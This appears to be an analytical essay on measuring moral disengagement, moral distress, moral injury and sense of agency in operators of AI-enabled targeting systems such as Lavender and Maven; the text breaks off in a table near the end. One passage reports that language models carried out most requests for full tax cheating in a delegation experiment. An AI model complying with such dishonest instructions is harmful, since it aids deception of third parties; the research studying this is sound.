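# Measuring moral engagement, moral distress and sense of agency in operators of military AI

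## What is being measured, and in whom?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort surveillance data and propose targets, and some weapons can select and attack targets on their own after a person has switched them on. Operators are the people who control, supervise or approve the actions of a weapon or targeting system, including the analysts and commanders who act on its recommendations. Some operators may feel too little responsibility for what the system does, and others may be harmed by feeling too much. Questionnaires, laboratory tasks, interviews and records of behaviour could in principle detect either condition. However, researchers developed most of these instruments for other groups, such as students, nurses, veterans and drone crews, so the scores may not describe targeting analysts accurately.

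### Four states behind one click

In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer described approving targets in Gaza selected by a program named Lavender. The officer, quoted by TRT World, reported spending 20 seconds on each target, handling dozens a day, and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to Fortune (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100, and the human check was mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify what they said. The Israeli military replied, in a statement quoted by The Conversation, that analysts must examine targets independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) judges the two accounts at least partly compatible. In both, a person is involved after the software's first pass, but the accounts differ on what that person does.

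An observer who saw only the click could not tell what state of mind the officer was in. Moral engagement means attending to the moral stakes of an action and feeling answerable for it. An engaged officer would spend the 20 seconds considering the man behind the score, who else is in the building and whether the record could be wrong. The psychologist Albert Bandura described the opposite, moral disengagement, as ways of thinking that let people do harm without blaming themselves. Another officer said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The remark may reflect disengagement or grief, since the same officer had just spoken of losing people on October 7, and one remark in an interview is not enough to tell which.

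Suppose instead that the officer thinks each target needs ten minutes but the queue allows 20 seconds. The likely result is moral distress, which is distress at being unable to do what one judges right, or at having to take part in what one judges wrong. Andrew Jameton introduced the term in 1984 for nurses who know the right course of action but whose institution makes it nearly impossible to follow. Some later definitions are broader. In *Moral distress*, Brown and Solbakk (2026) sorted 58 papers on healthcare workers by how they define the term. Of these, 25 require an institutional obstacle, 19 also allow inner obstacles such as a lack of courage, and 14 extend the term beyond obstacles. Brown and Solbakk themselves require an obstacle, and describe the experience as an "I must" that runs into an "I can't". *What is 'moral distress' in nursing?*, a study of critical care nurses, also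 reports distress from conflict and uncertainty.

The disagreement matters for targeting. An analyst who cannot tell whether the man on the screen is a fighter does not know what the right action is. Under Jameton's definition, this is moral uncertainty, not moral distress, because the analyst is not being kept from doing something they know is right. The broad definitions include it as moral distress, so two moral distress questionnaires could classify this analyst differently.

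Moral injury is lasting harm, such as shame, guilt or lost trust, after an event that violated one's moral beliefs. The idea grew out of work with veterans. VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues (2025), in *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder*, define distress and injury in almost the same words, except that injury persists. They also note that a person can go through a "potentially morally injurious event" without being injured. In September 2025 the American Psychiatric Association widened a category in its diagnostic manual to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem", according to Harvard University's *DSM recognizes moral injury, thanks to Human Flourishing Program research* (2025). The change makes moral problems a proper matter for clinical attention but does not classify moral injury as a disorder.

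Sense of agency is the feeling of control over one's actions and their consequences, as Moore (2016) describes it in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* It has no moral content of its own, and even switching on a lamp produces it. Psychologists distinguish the immediate feeling of agency, which accompanies a movement, from a later judgment of agency, which *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* describes as open to beliefs and context. Researchers mostly use questionnaires to ask about the judgment. They estimate the feeling indirectly, for example through temporal binding (also called intentional binding), which *How aging shapes our sense of agency* explains as the perceived shortening of the interval between an action and its effect. The Lavender officer's complaint about adding nothing comes closest to a judgment of low agency, but it doesn't show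 whether the officer was morally engaged, distressed or, later, injured.

### Who sits where

Operators work in very different seats, and the differences bear on which of these states they are likely to reach.

| Role | Sees | Decides | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator: a pilot, sensor operator or analyst who works with a remotely piloted aircraft from a distance | Video of the target, often before and after a strike | How to fly, track and aim, under orders | The attack, up to the release of the weapon |
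| User of a decision-support system | A marked object or a name, often with little of the reasoning behind it | Whether to accept the recommendation | That one recommendation |
| Supervisor of an autonomous weapon system | The weapon's status and what its sensors detect | Whether to activate it and when to step in | An engagement, if there is time to notice and act |
| Commander | Summaries from staff and software | Limits of place and time, and whether to strike | The operation, though seldom an engagement already under way |

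A decision-support system is software that gives information or recommends an action, which a human then accepts or rejects. The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, which reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a screen on which a yellow box appears around a possible target in satellite or drone video. The user can select the target, compare the available means of attack by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. These steps used to require eight or nine systems, and combining them in one window makes the roles of analyst and commander less distinct. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps used Maven to match, with about 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

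CSIS maintains that this speed need not reduce analytical rigor. The journalist Katrina Manson is less sure. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little understanding of why the software had flagged anything. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing voiced a similar fear about verification. CSIS offers no measurements of users' judgment and Manson describes only one man, so it remains unclear whether the speed reduces rigor.

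An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Automated air defences already work roughly like this, completing engagements alone but only within narrow limits that a person set in advance, as War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* notes. The supervisor's power to stop the machine can be nominal, as in a civilian case that S. Kate Devitt (2022), a researcher at the University of Queensland, recounts in the chapter *Bad, Mad, and Cooked*. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was on her phone. The car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact. A year earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which ended the conversation that had helped keep drivers alert.

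Commanders usually see the least of any single target but have the clearest legal duty. American law makes them responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences but sets no explicit limit on where AI may enter the process, according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). Much of the policy debate concerns meaningful human control, the disputed standard that humans must retain enough understanding and influence over a weapon to be responsible for its effects. Under one proposal that Devitt cites, control is sufficient when commanders can prevent and suppress violations of the law of war by their forces. Experts disagree even about parts of the standard. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) summarises a study in which soldiers, philosophers and engineers agreed that systems and operators need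 moral sensitivity but disagreed about how much initiative a system may take. The standard applies to the whole arrangement of people and machines, so an arrangement could meet it on paper even if the person at the screen has stopped paying attention.

### Too little, enough, too much

Devitt arranges operators' possible states on Aristotle's pattern of a virtue between two vices. Morally disengaged operators lack a sense of responsibility. Morally engaged operators feel responsible. Morally injured operators feel more responsible than is warranted by their part in a large system of orders, software and national policy. Devitt did not test this conceptual scheme on operators, but proposes interview questions for doing so, and leaves each nation to decide how much responsibility its operators ought to feel.

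Devitt describes two situations that lead to injury. An extreme moral witness experiences the target's humanity so intensely that harming the target clashes with the witness's own beliefs. A person in a moral crumple zone, a term Devitt takes from M. C. Elish, absorbs the blame for an accident that was only partly in that person's control. Devitt's military example is the American bombing of a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, which killed 42 people. The military punished twelve of the sixteen personnel involved, and the charity never learned who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible. The example fits imperfectly because one of the twelve was a general.

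A single scale from disengagement through engagement to injury would let one questionnaire place every operator and give designers one variable to adjust, but it does not fit people in the crumple zone. Some of Devitt's suggestions, such as software that shortens disturbing footage or spreads it across a team so that no one person sees too much, assume something close to such a scale. That is plausible for the moral witness. But Devitt writes that people caught in the crumple zone may understand the situation perfectly well and yet lack any sense of agency, as cogs in a machine. They combine an apparent sign of disengagement with the harm that belongs at the other end of the scale.

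*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of the ethics of people who work with drone swarms, disputes the idea that distance and reduced control protect operators. Jammed sensors or contradictory information can leave them powerless when they most need to act. They can feel "tragic remorse" even when they broke no procedure and nobody holds them responsible. They may also come to doubt whether the system's criteria are fair, and then to distrust the organisation that told them to rely on it.

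That last route shows a further problem with the line. On the definition that VanderWeele and colleagues propose, moral injury can come from a threat to one's sense of the goodness of other people or of institutions. An analyst who learns that superiors knew the target list was bad may suffer for years without feeling excessively responsible. Engagement is also a state during the task, while injury persists afterwards, so an operator could feel little on the day and a great deal a year later. The line still describes one real trade-off, between showing operators enough of the target to keep them engaged and showing them so much that it hurts them. But it is a poor basis for measurement, because a low score for felt agency could come from someone who has stopped caring or from someone developing a moral injury, and only separate measures of guilt, distrust and attention would distinguish them.

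### Being responsible and feeling responsible

The word "responsible" also needs careful definition. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which Devitt adopts, distinguishes five kinds of responsibility. Causal responsibility is about which event made another happen, moral responsibility is about who is answerable for it, and legal responsibility is about who is liable. Role responsibility is about whose duty it was to do something, and virtue responsibility is about how trustworthy a person or organisation is. The list does not include felt responsibility, meaning how responsible a person reports being, which is the kind a questionnaire measures most directly.

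Devitt sets three conditions for moral responsibility: freedom over one's decision, knowledge of the circumstances, and the capacity to act on one's intentions. Software can weaken all three while the person stays formally in charge. Devitt's companion paper, *Meaningful human command* (2023), concludes that soldiers in this position, whom it calls "cooked", are not responsible for their decisions. A court might still find them liable.

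An operator's feelings about a death may not match their moral responsibility for it, so accident reports and court findings cannot replace asking operators what they feel. For example, an analyst might approve a house as a target on the software's recommendation without looking at a second video feed, open on the desk, that shows children in the yard. The strike kills a family. On the account of blame that Devitt uses, failing to consider probable harm is negligence, so the analyst is morally responsible, but may not feel responsible because the software chose the house. If the analyst had instead studied every feed, the yard had been empty, and the error had been in an address that nobody at that desk could have checked, the approval would still have contributed to the deaths. The analyst would have lacked the knowledge that blame requires, but might still lie awake over the deaths.

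### What a score can support

Score reliability is how consistently an instrument measures. If an analyst fills in the same questionnaire twice within two uneventful weeks, the two scores should roughly agree. System reliability is how consistently a machine performs as intended. Tech Brew reports that in tests by the American military, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time as of 2024, compared with about 84% for human analysts. Those percentages don't show whether a questionnaire for Maven's users gives consistent scores.

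Validity is how far evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score, so a questionnaire that is valid for one use may not be valid for another. Evidence from nurses might justify using it to compare hospital wards, but not to decide whether a drone analyst is fit for the next shift. Consistent scores do not guarantee validity either. A scale meant to measure guilt over a strike could give the same score every week because it is measuring a steady, general low mood instead.

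Automation bias is the behavioural tendency to follow an automated recommendation without adequate checking. A user who accepted every label at Maven's 2024 accuracy would approve about two wrong labels in every five. A high acceptance rate does not prove bias, because users also accept correct recommendations after checking them. The acceptance rate is also a poor guide to how responsible users feel, since someone who approves everything unchecked may feel fully answerable for each approval, while a careful checker may feel that their approval is a formality.

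## Can questionnaires measure moral disengagement in weapon operators?

Albert Bandura's theory holds that most people keep to their moral standards because they expect to condemn themselves for breaking them, which he calls self-censure. Moral disengagement removes the self-condemnation but not the standards, so a person can sincerely believe that killing civilians is wrong and still help to do it. Bandura described eight mechanisms of moral disengagement and applied them to drones in *Disengaging morality from robotic war* (2017). The right-hand column below illustrates each one with an invented thought from an operator who has just approved a strike.

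| Mechanism | What the person does | What the operator might think |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Gives the harm a worthy purpose | "This protects the convoy." |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the harm a harmless name | "We serviced the target." |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the harm beside something worse | "Artillery would have flattened the street." |
| Displacement of responsibility | Assigns the decision to an authority | "The commander ordered it." |
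| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the decision over a group | "Nine people looked at this before me." |
| Distortion of consequences | Ignores, minimises or disputes the damage | "No report of civilians means no civilians." |
| Dehumanisation | Denies the victims human qualities | "They're animals." |
| Attribution of blame | Holds the victims responsible for their fate | "They chose to stand next to him." |

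Bandura's examples come from the American drone programme, where people called the file on a suspect a "baseball card" and a successful strike a "jackpot". Officials often counted bystanders as enemies killed in action until someone proved otherwise. Bandura treats this labelling as euphemism, but it also distorts the consequences, because nobody can then work out the civilian toll. The mechanisms of moral disengagement overlap in questionnaire answers too, which is one reason researchers usually add the answers into a single total.

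Any of the thoughts in the table may also be true. Artillery might have killed more people, and the commander did give the order. The theory is about how such thoughts quiet self-condemnation, but a questionnaire shows only whether a person agrees with them.

### Blaming the machine

Displacement and diffusion of responsibility are the forms of moral disengagement that matter most for AI-enabled weapons, because operators can now blame the software. *Why Employees Do Bad Things* (Moore, Detert and colleagues, 2012) defines displacement as attributing one's actions to authority figures who ordered or tacitly condoned them, and diffusion as dispersing responsibility across the members of a group. A targeting program is neither an authority figure nor a member of the group, so neither definition clearly covers blaming it.

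Operators might come to see an AI system as a superior. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu borrows H. C. Kelman's 1973 account of massacres, in which authorisation relieves people of the need to judge for themselves. Güneysu argues that after a run of successful operations, soldiers will treat the machine's suggestions as if they were orders from a seasoned veteran, and feel obliged to follow them without feeling personally responsible. This prediction is theoretical and depends on the machine performing well, since an analyst who has often seen Maven mislabel objects has less reason to defer to it.

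Diffusion of responsibility does not require such trust. Bandura notes that organisations can divide destructive work into small segments that each look benign. Software adds more such segments. One team labels the training images, another sets the score above which a person becomes a candidate for attack, an analyst confirms the match and a commander approves the strike.

Experiments on cheating give some evidence that people do use machines in this way. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, report 13 experiments. In the first study, 597 people took part in a task with ten private die rolls, each paying one cent per point reported. An honest reporter could expect about 35 cents, and someone who always claimed a six would get 60. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. The others had to let a machine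 report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

- About 75% were honest when they had to specify which number the machine should report for each roll.
- About 50% were honest when they trained the machine by choosing one of three example datasets.
- About 15% were honest when they only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues attribute the decline to plausible deniability, since the dial lets people obtain a lie without asking for one. The interfaces also offered different options, which makes the percentages hard to compare directly, but the main results held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead.

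There is much less evidence that people request more cheating from a machine than from a human helper. When participants wrote instructions in plain language for the die task, Köbis and colleagues found no reliable difference. In a later tax game, participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%. But human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, whereas four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 60% to 95%.

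Tontrup and Sprigman studied selfishness instead of lying in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*. Each participant divided $10 with a stranger and could involve ChatGPT, which then carried out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. About 35% involved it, although doing so made the experiment much longer, and they gave significantly less. People with generous dispositions were more likely to involve ChatGPT, so the lower giving probably wasn't due to selfish people preferring the AI. Participants who attributed more responsibility to ChatGPT were also more likely to involve it. These findings fit the idea that participants wanted to shift blame to it.

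None of this evidence comes from lawful killing under orders. Cheating on a die roll is wrong by most participants' own standards and pays them a few cents. An operator gains no money from a strike, may be right to carry it out, and may face punishment for refusing. A researcher can also count false reports by comparing them with the true die roll, but has no equivalent standard for a targeting analyst's approvals.

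Another difference is that a person in the dial condition sets a goal and the machine decides how to pursue it, much as a commander sets limits for an autonomous weapon system. The user of a decision-support system accepts or rejects a specific proposal, so the dial result may not apply to that job. The experiments also show only that conduct changed, not what participants felt or whether their sense of responsibility changed. Köbis and colleagues asked about moral emotions in all four of their studies but could find no clear interpretation of the answers.

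### Who has answered the scales

Bandura, Barbaranelli, Caprara and Pastorelli wrote the first questionnaire on all eight mechanisms in 1996 to study bullying among 10-to-15-year-olds. It has four items per mechanism, and the course notes *Moral Disengagement* reproduce one for each. The item for moral justification is "It is alright to lie to keep your friends out of trouble." The item for diffusion states that if a group decides to do something harmful, it is unfair to blame any one child in it. The score reliability was 0.82, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent measurement. *Propiedades Psicométricas de la Versión Española de la Escala de Propensión* (Navas, Sánchez-García and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single underlying factor explained only 16.2% of the variation in answers. Analyses of later adaptations have found anywhere from one factor to eight.

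The best-known military scale measures moral disengagement in supporting wars, not in fighting them. McAlister (2001), in *Moral Disengagement*, gave 15 questions to 128 secondary school students in the United States and Finland and found score reliabilities between 0.85 and 0.90 across national and gender groups. American students were more disengaged than Finnish ones, and males more than females. High scorers were much more likely to support the bombing of Iraq and Yugoslavia.

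The questionnaire's ability to predict support for force in Iraq is less impressive than it looks. *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force*, Reichert's review of 12 articles, describes the format as an introductory question followed by 15 conditions, with respondents rating on a five-point scale whether they agree with using force in each. Someone who accepts force under many conditions will tend to accept it in Iraq, so the questionnaire partly measures the same opinion it predicts. The problem is worse for soldiers, because a person who thought force was never justified would be unlikely to become an operator, so a high score could simply reflect the choice of career.

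McAlister also tested whether the scores could change. In a randomised experiment, 73 American university students read or heard a short message promoting either moral disengagement or resistance to it, then answered the questionnaire again. Scores rose in one group and fell in the other, as intended. The groups also came to differ in their opinions of the bombing of Yugoslavia and in their willingness to sign letters about it to a member of Congress. Persuasion can therefore change scores within minutes. This sensitivity is useful for evaluating a training course, but if a commander gave the questionnaire straight after a mission briefing, the scores might mostly reflect the briefing.

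McAlister, Bandura and Owen (2006) gave a shorter, 11-item version to a random national sample of American adults. The September 11 attacks happened partway through the survey. Moral disengagement rose afterwards, and in the researchers' statistical model this rise accounted for the whole increase in support for military force. Reichert points out that the study did not control for other influences, so it shows correlation, not causation.

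Members of execution teams resemble weapon operators more than students do, since they take part in lawful killing as a job. According to *Moral Disengagement*, a 2005 study of these teams by Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo concluded that moral disengagement helps prison workers perform the tasks an execution requires. But execution team members know in advance who will die and that a court has ordered it, while a targeting analyst may be unsure of both the identity and the legal status of the person on the screen.

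The best-developed general instrument for adults is Moore and colleagues' scale of the propensity to morally disengage. They tested 74 items on 454 full-time employees and kept 47 for a study of 194 adults recruited through a British university laboratory. The resulting 24-, 16- and 8-item forms had reliabilities of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80. In later samples of undergraduates, MBA students and employees in the southern United States, the scale predicted several kinds of misconduct, including a decision to commit fraud and unethical acts reported by supervisors and coworkers. In Spain, Navas and colleagues tested all three forms on 342 adults from the general population and found similar reliabilities of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.78. The eight-item form fitted their data best.

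The longer forms are more reliable mainly because they are longer. The coefficient that Moore and colleagues report, Cronbach's alpha, is approximately

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between two items. Working backwards, r is about 0.33 for the eight-item form and 0.27 for the 24-item form. The extra items agree with one another slightly less, but adding more of them averages out more of the noise. Alpha also comes from a single sitting, so it doesn't show whether an operator would get the same score a fortnight later.

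A single total can also hide operators' tendency to shift responsibility. Only two of the eight mechanisms, displacement and diffusion of responsibility, concern shifting responsibility, and each mechanism has the same number of items. Suppose an analyst answers 7 (strongly agree) to every item about those two and 1 (strongly disagree) to every other item. The average is (2 × 7 + 6 × 1) / 8 = 2.5, well below the midpoint of 4, so the analyst would look morally engaged despite putting all the blame on others.

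The reliabilities above come from samples of schoolchildren, students, civilian employees and other members of the public, not serving weapon operators. Other studies may have tested operators.

### Two draft items

A new scale could ask about the machine directly. Two plausible items, rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with agreement counting as disengagement, might be:

1. When the targeting system proposes a strike, responsibility for the outcome is not mine alone.
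2. An operator who follows the system's recommendation should not take the blame if the system was wrong.

In a hypothetical group of three analysts, the careful one studies every available feed but once approved a strike on a wrong address that nobody at that desk could have checked. The careless one never looks at the feeds and blames the software for errors. The self-blaming one checks everything and feels solely responsible for every death, including those caused by errors earlier in the process.

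| Analyst | Item 1 | Item 2 | Total out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Careless | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Self-blaming | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The careful analyst is right about item 1, since programmers, intelligence staff and a commander all contributed to the strike. Item 2 is true of an operator who checked properly and false of one who didn't, so "agree" is a reasonable answer from someone thinking of the wrong address. Yet for describing shared control accurately, the careful analyst scores 9 out of 10 for disengagement, one point less than the careless analyst. The best score goes to someone who feels more responsible than the facts warrant, a state that Devitt associates with moral injury.

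It would help to ask about a duty instead of a share of blame, with an item such as "If the system has already checked a target, I do not need to look at the second video feed." A careful analyst can reject this statement while still believing that responsibility is shared. But the item also partly measures automation bias, and it gives the wrong result in a unit where somebody else has the job of watching the second feed. Whoever writes the scoring key must first know what the person in each role can see, decide and stop, because the same answer may be an excuse from a supervisor who had five minutes to intervene but accurate from one who had half a second.

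### What a low score leaves out

A low disengagement score shows that a person rejected the excuses on the questionnaire, but not that they are morally engaged. People need excuses only when they apply their moral standards to what they are doing, and an analyst who sees the target queue as a data-cleaning task may have no self-condemnation to avoid. Asked in a quiet room whether it is acceptable to blame one's superiors for wrongdoing, this analyst may sincerely say no. A colleague who thinks about the people in the queue all day may give the same answer, so the question may not distinguish between them.

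Moore and colleagues wrote the general scale's items about common misconduct, such as lying, cheating and stealing, so that they would suit any adult. This makes the scale less relevant to weapon operators, who can be scrupulous about expenses but inattentive about targets. The scale also measures a propensity, meaning a stable tendency to disengage. Navas and colleagues distinguish this from disengagement as a state, which concerns how a person judges one particular act. A propensity score might help to compare recruits, but it is poorly suited to comparing two screen designs, because a bad design could lead people with low propensities to disengage while they use it.

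Positive measures, such as scales of moral identity, might fill part of the gap. Moral identity is how important being a moral person is to someone's self-image. On Aquino and Reed's 2002 scale, respondents see a list of traits such as caring, compassionate and fair, and rate statements such as "I strongly desire to have these characteristics." Score reliability for the five items on inner commitment was 0.87 in Moore and colleagues' British sample but only 0.64 in the Spanish one. Spanish adults with stronger inner moral identity were less prone to disengage, as the theory predicts.

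There is some evidence that moral identity matters for attitudes to war. Reichert describes a 2007 experiment in which Aquino and colleagues made people more aware of their moral identity, which tended to neutralise the effect of moral disengagement. This suggests that a person's identity affects them only when it is on their mind, a point Moore and colleagues also make. An analyst who cares deeply about being compassionate might still not think about compassion during a 20-second approval.

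Moral attentiveness, the habit of noticing moral questions in everyday life, is closer to what an operator needs on shift. A scale for it would cover the attention that moral engagement requires, but not the feeling of being answerable. It would also measure only a general habit, as respondents see it in themselves, and even an attentive operator can miss children in a yard because the software opened a different window.

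### The dispute over drone crews

Drone crews are the closest large group of operators about whom moral disengagement theory has been publicly debated. Bandura wrote that drone pilots "switch their moral control off and on" between their shifts and their family lives. He admitted that secrecy left little information about their attitudes, and he inferred much of this from their actions. He also reported facts that seem to count against his claim. Nearly half of drone operators experienced high levels of stress, according to a 2011 New York Times article, and crews saw the carnage in detail. The Air Force attributed the stress to workload, but Bandura thought watching people die was the more likely cause. He noted that civilian deaths haunted the pilots while the deaths of combatants did not.

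Peter Lee, who studies military ethics at the University of Portsmouth, thought this evidence supported the opposite conclusion. *Drone crews and moral engagement* (2017) draws on his eight months of research with British Reaper crews, during which he watched missile strikes in real time and interviewed 72 members of the Reaper community. A crew might follow a man for weeks, learn when he ate and prayed, watch him play with his children, and then keep watching after the strike while his family received the body. Crews also regularly refused shots that could have killed civilians, sometimes leaving friendly soldiers under fire. Lee interpreted the resulting distress, including post-traumatic stress disorder, as a sign of moral engagement.

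In his reply, *Moral disengagement revisited* (2017), Bandura argued that soldiers can be morally engaged in a cause they believe to be just and still need moral disengagement to do the killing it involves without being emotionally devastated. He accepted that British crews faced a real dilemma when a strict rule against civilian casualties stopped them from defending their own side, and that either choice could make them feel guilty.

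The reply makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. If a calm pilot is taken as evidence that disengagement worked and a distressed pilot as evidence that it failed, no pilot could be evidence against the theory. Lee's inference also has gaps, because distress after a strike doesn't establish what the pilot was attending to beforehand, and long shifts can wear people down without any moral cause. The refused shots are better evidence because they happened at the moment of decision, but they are still ambiguous. The crews worked under a policy of zero civilian casualties, so they may have refused out of obedience.

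Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different crews. Bandura was writing mainly about American strikes on suspected terrorists, often far from American ground troops, while Lee's crews flew in a recognised armed conflict against Islamic State. There was also little systematic research to settle the matter. *Psychological Dimensions of Drone Warfare* (Hijazi, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017), published the same year, found that psychological studies of drones' impact were limited and that much of the discussion came from parties with an interest in defending or condemning drones.

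Lee and Bandura disagreed about how to classify a remark by a British sensor operator, who had called Islamic State fighters "the easiest enemy I will ever fight against" because of their executions of gay men and their enslavement of Yazidi women and girls. Lee considered this a legitimate moral comparison, while Bandura classified it as dehumanisation. If a questionnaire item used the operator's words, Bandura would presumably count agreement as moral disengagement and Lee would not. They would disagree in the same way about any operator who had good reasons for thinking the enemy wicked. Bandura's own distinction between mission and killing would also require at least two scores, whereas the general propensity scale gives one.

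## What do moral distress and moral injury scales capture in remote operators?

Lee took the distress of Reaper crews as a sign of moral engagement, but he relied on interviews and observation and did not score it. Questionnaires on moral distress and moral injury would let researchers compare crews. However, some existing scales measure what happened to a person, some how upsetting it was, and some what lasting damage it did. Researchers sometimes treat a score for one as a score for another.

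### Events and outcomes

*Moral orienting systems*, a review of the field, traces the idea of moral injury to Jonathan Shay, who in 1994 described combat veterans whose leaders had betrayed "what's right". Brett Litz and colleagues broadened the idea in 2009 to include things people had done, failed to prevent, witnessed or learned about. The main scales therefore include items about both one's own conduct and other people's.

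| Scale | What respondents rate | Scoring | Test groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Injury Events Scale | Nine statements about witnessing wrongdoing, violating one's own values and feeling betrayed | 1 to 6 each, total 9 to 54 | US Marines, then other military groups |
| Moral Injury Outcome Scale | 14 statements about shame and lost trust in the past month, with one worst event in mind | 0 to 4 each, total 0 to 56 | Veterans and serving personnel in five countries |
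| Moral Injury and Distress Scale | 18 statements about emotional, cognitive, behavioural, social and spiritual after-effects | 0 to 4 each, total 0 to 72 | Veterans, healthcare workers and first responders |

The Events Scale measures reactions as well as events. One statement is about having seen immoral acts, and another is about being troubled by them. Someone who saw an atrocity and has come to terms with it might answer 6 and 1, which adds 7 points to the total. Someone who half-suspects that a strike was wrong and is mildly bothered might add the same 7 points by answering 4 and 3.

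A high total also shows only that a person was exposed to such events, which may not have done lasting harm. *Moral Injury in Gaza*, a survey of healthcare workers there after October 2023, used six items adapted from the scale and took greater exposure as "signifying a higher level of moral injury". That is a mistake if most people who go through such events recover. In *Defining and Assessing the Syndrome of Moral Injury*, Litz, Plouffe and colleagues (2022) say that 24% to 40% of deployed service members and combat veterans report such an event, but they expect clinically significant moral injury to be rare.

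Litz, Plouffe and colleagues developed the items of the Moral Injury Outcome Scale from interviews with military personnel, clinicians and chaplains. Respondents first say whether the event involved something they did or failed to do, something they saw someone else do or fail to do, or someone else's conduct that affected them directly. They then rate seven statements about shame, such as "I am not the good person I thought I was", and seven about violated trust, such as "I have lost faith in humanity". Finally, they rate how hard the experience has made it to function in eight areas of life, including work, friendships and religious faith (official form, *The Moral Injury Outcome Scale*, Litz, Phelps and colleagues, 2021).

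The questions on functioning matter because Litz and his co-workers place the boundary between moral distress and moral injury mainly at impairment. In a later paper on the prevalence of moral injury in US veterans, Litz and others describe moral distress as a preclinical state on the same continuum as moral injury. VanderWeele and colleagues put the boundary at persistence instead. A sensor operator might feel ashamed of one strike for six years but still fly well and get on with his family. He would have a moral injury by VanderWeele's definition but probably moral distress by Litz's, so the two definitions could give different prevalence figures for the same squadron.

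The Outcome Scale's total score had good reliability in the five samples that the researchers used to refine it, with coefficients from 0.85 to 0.90. There is less evidence that a person's score is stable over time. The researchers compared answers that 17 Israeli soldiers and veterans gave a week apart, after removing one outlier, and estimated that 95% of the differences between the two totals would fall between about −9 and +9 points. An analyst whose score rose from 20 to 28 after a bad week might therefore not have changed.

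Comparing groups is even harder. In the American sample, people who reported a morally injurious event averaged 33.6 points. Those who reported none answered about another stressful experience and averaged 20.9. Litz and colleagues concluded that moral injury is specifically linked to morally injurious events. But Israelis who reported a morally injurious event averaged only 14.6, well below the Americans who reported none. The Israelis were younger, answered in Hebrew and were recruited through different channels, any of which might explain the difference. Until the cause is known, a threshold from one force would be a poor guide to injury in another.

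The scores also overlap with those for other conditions. The researchers deliberately left out typical symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and depression, yet in the American sample the total score correlated at 0.73 with a measure of PTSD and 0.62 with a measure of depression. They had not yet tested whether the scale could distinguish moral injury from related conditions. A drone analyst with ordinary depression might agree with the statement "I feel like I don't deserve a good life" without having any strike in mind.

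Separate scores for shame and lost trust would still be useful for operators. A person in Devitt's moral crumple zone might be ashamed, while an analyst who discovered that superiors knew the target list was bad might mainly have lost trust. The two subscales correlated at only 0.45 among Australians and 0.58 among Israelis, so one person's two scores could differ considerably. Among the Americans, most of whom had served in ground combat roles, the correlation was 0.85, and Litz and colleagues suggest that only the total score may be valid for similar groups. Nobody knows how strongly the two scores would correlate among drone crews.

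In *The Moral Injury and Distress Scale*, Norman, Griffin and colleagues (2023) objected that earlier measures focused on war veterans and on exposure to events instead of what followed. Respondents usually fill in the scale themselves, though a clinician can read it to them, according to *Moral Injury and Distress Scale (MIDS)* (2024), a reference page from ISTSS, a society for traumatic stress research. The scale also covers healthcare workers and first responders, so it depends less on memories of ground combat. However, it combines distress and injury into one total, so the meaning of a middling score is unclear. In *The role of measurement in moral injury care*, Griffin, Warner and colleagues (2026) instead used latent profile analysis, which groups people by their pattern of answers rather than ranking them on a total. Such profiles could be useful for operators, who may feel heavy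 shame but little distrust, or the reverse.

### Two ways to score zero

Hospital researchers usually measure moral distress by multiplying. One of the main instruments is the Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals, whose German version Forster, Byrne and colleagues (2026) validated in *Linguistic and psychometric validation of a German version* with intensive care nurses. Each of the 27 items in the original describes a situation, such as having more patients than one can safely care for. Respondents rate how often it happens, *f*, and how distressing it is, *d*, both from 0 to 4. The total is

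M = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₂₇d₂₇

so each item contributes at most 16 points and the maximum is 432. The multiplication makes sense for a hospital that wants to know where its staff carry the heaviest burden, because a terrible situation that never happens on a ward adds nothing to that ward's burden.

For operators it causes trouble. Suppose a targeting unit adapted the item about patients to read "I have to approve more targets than I can properly check." Five analysts might answer like this:

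| Analyst | Frequency | Distress | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in a unit with plenty of time | 0 | 4 | 0 |
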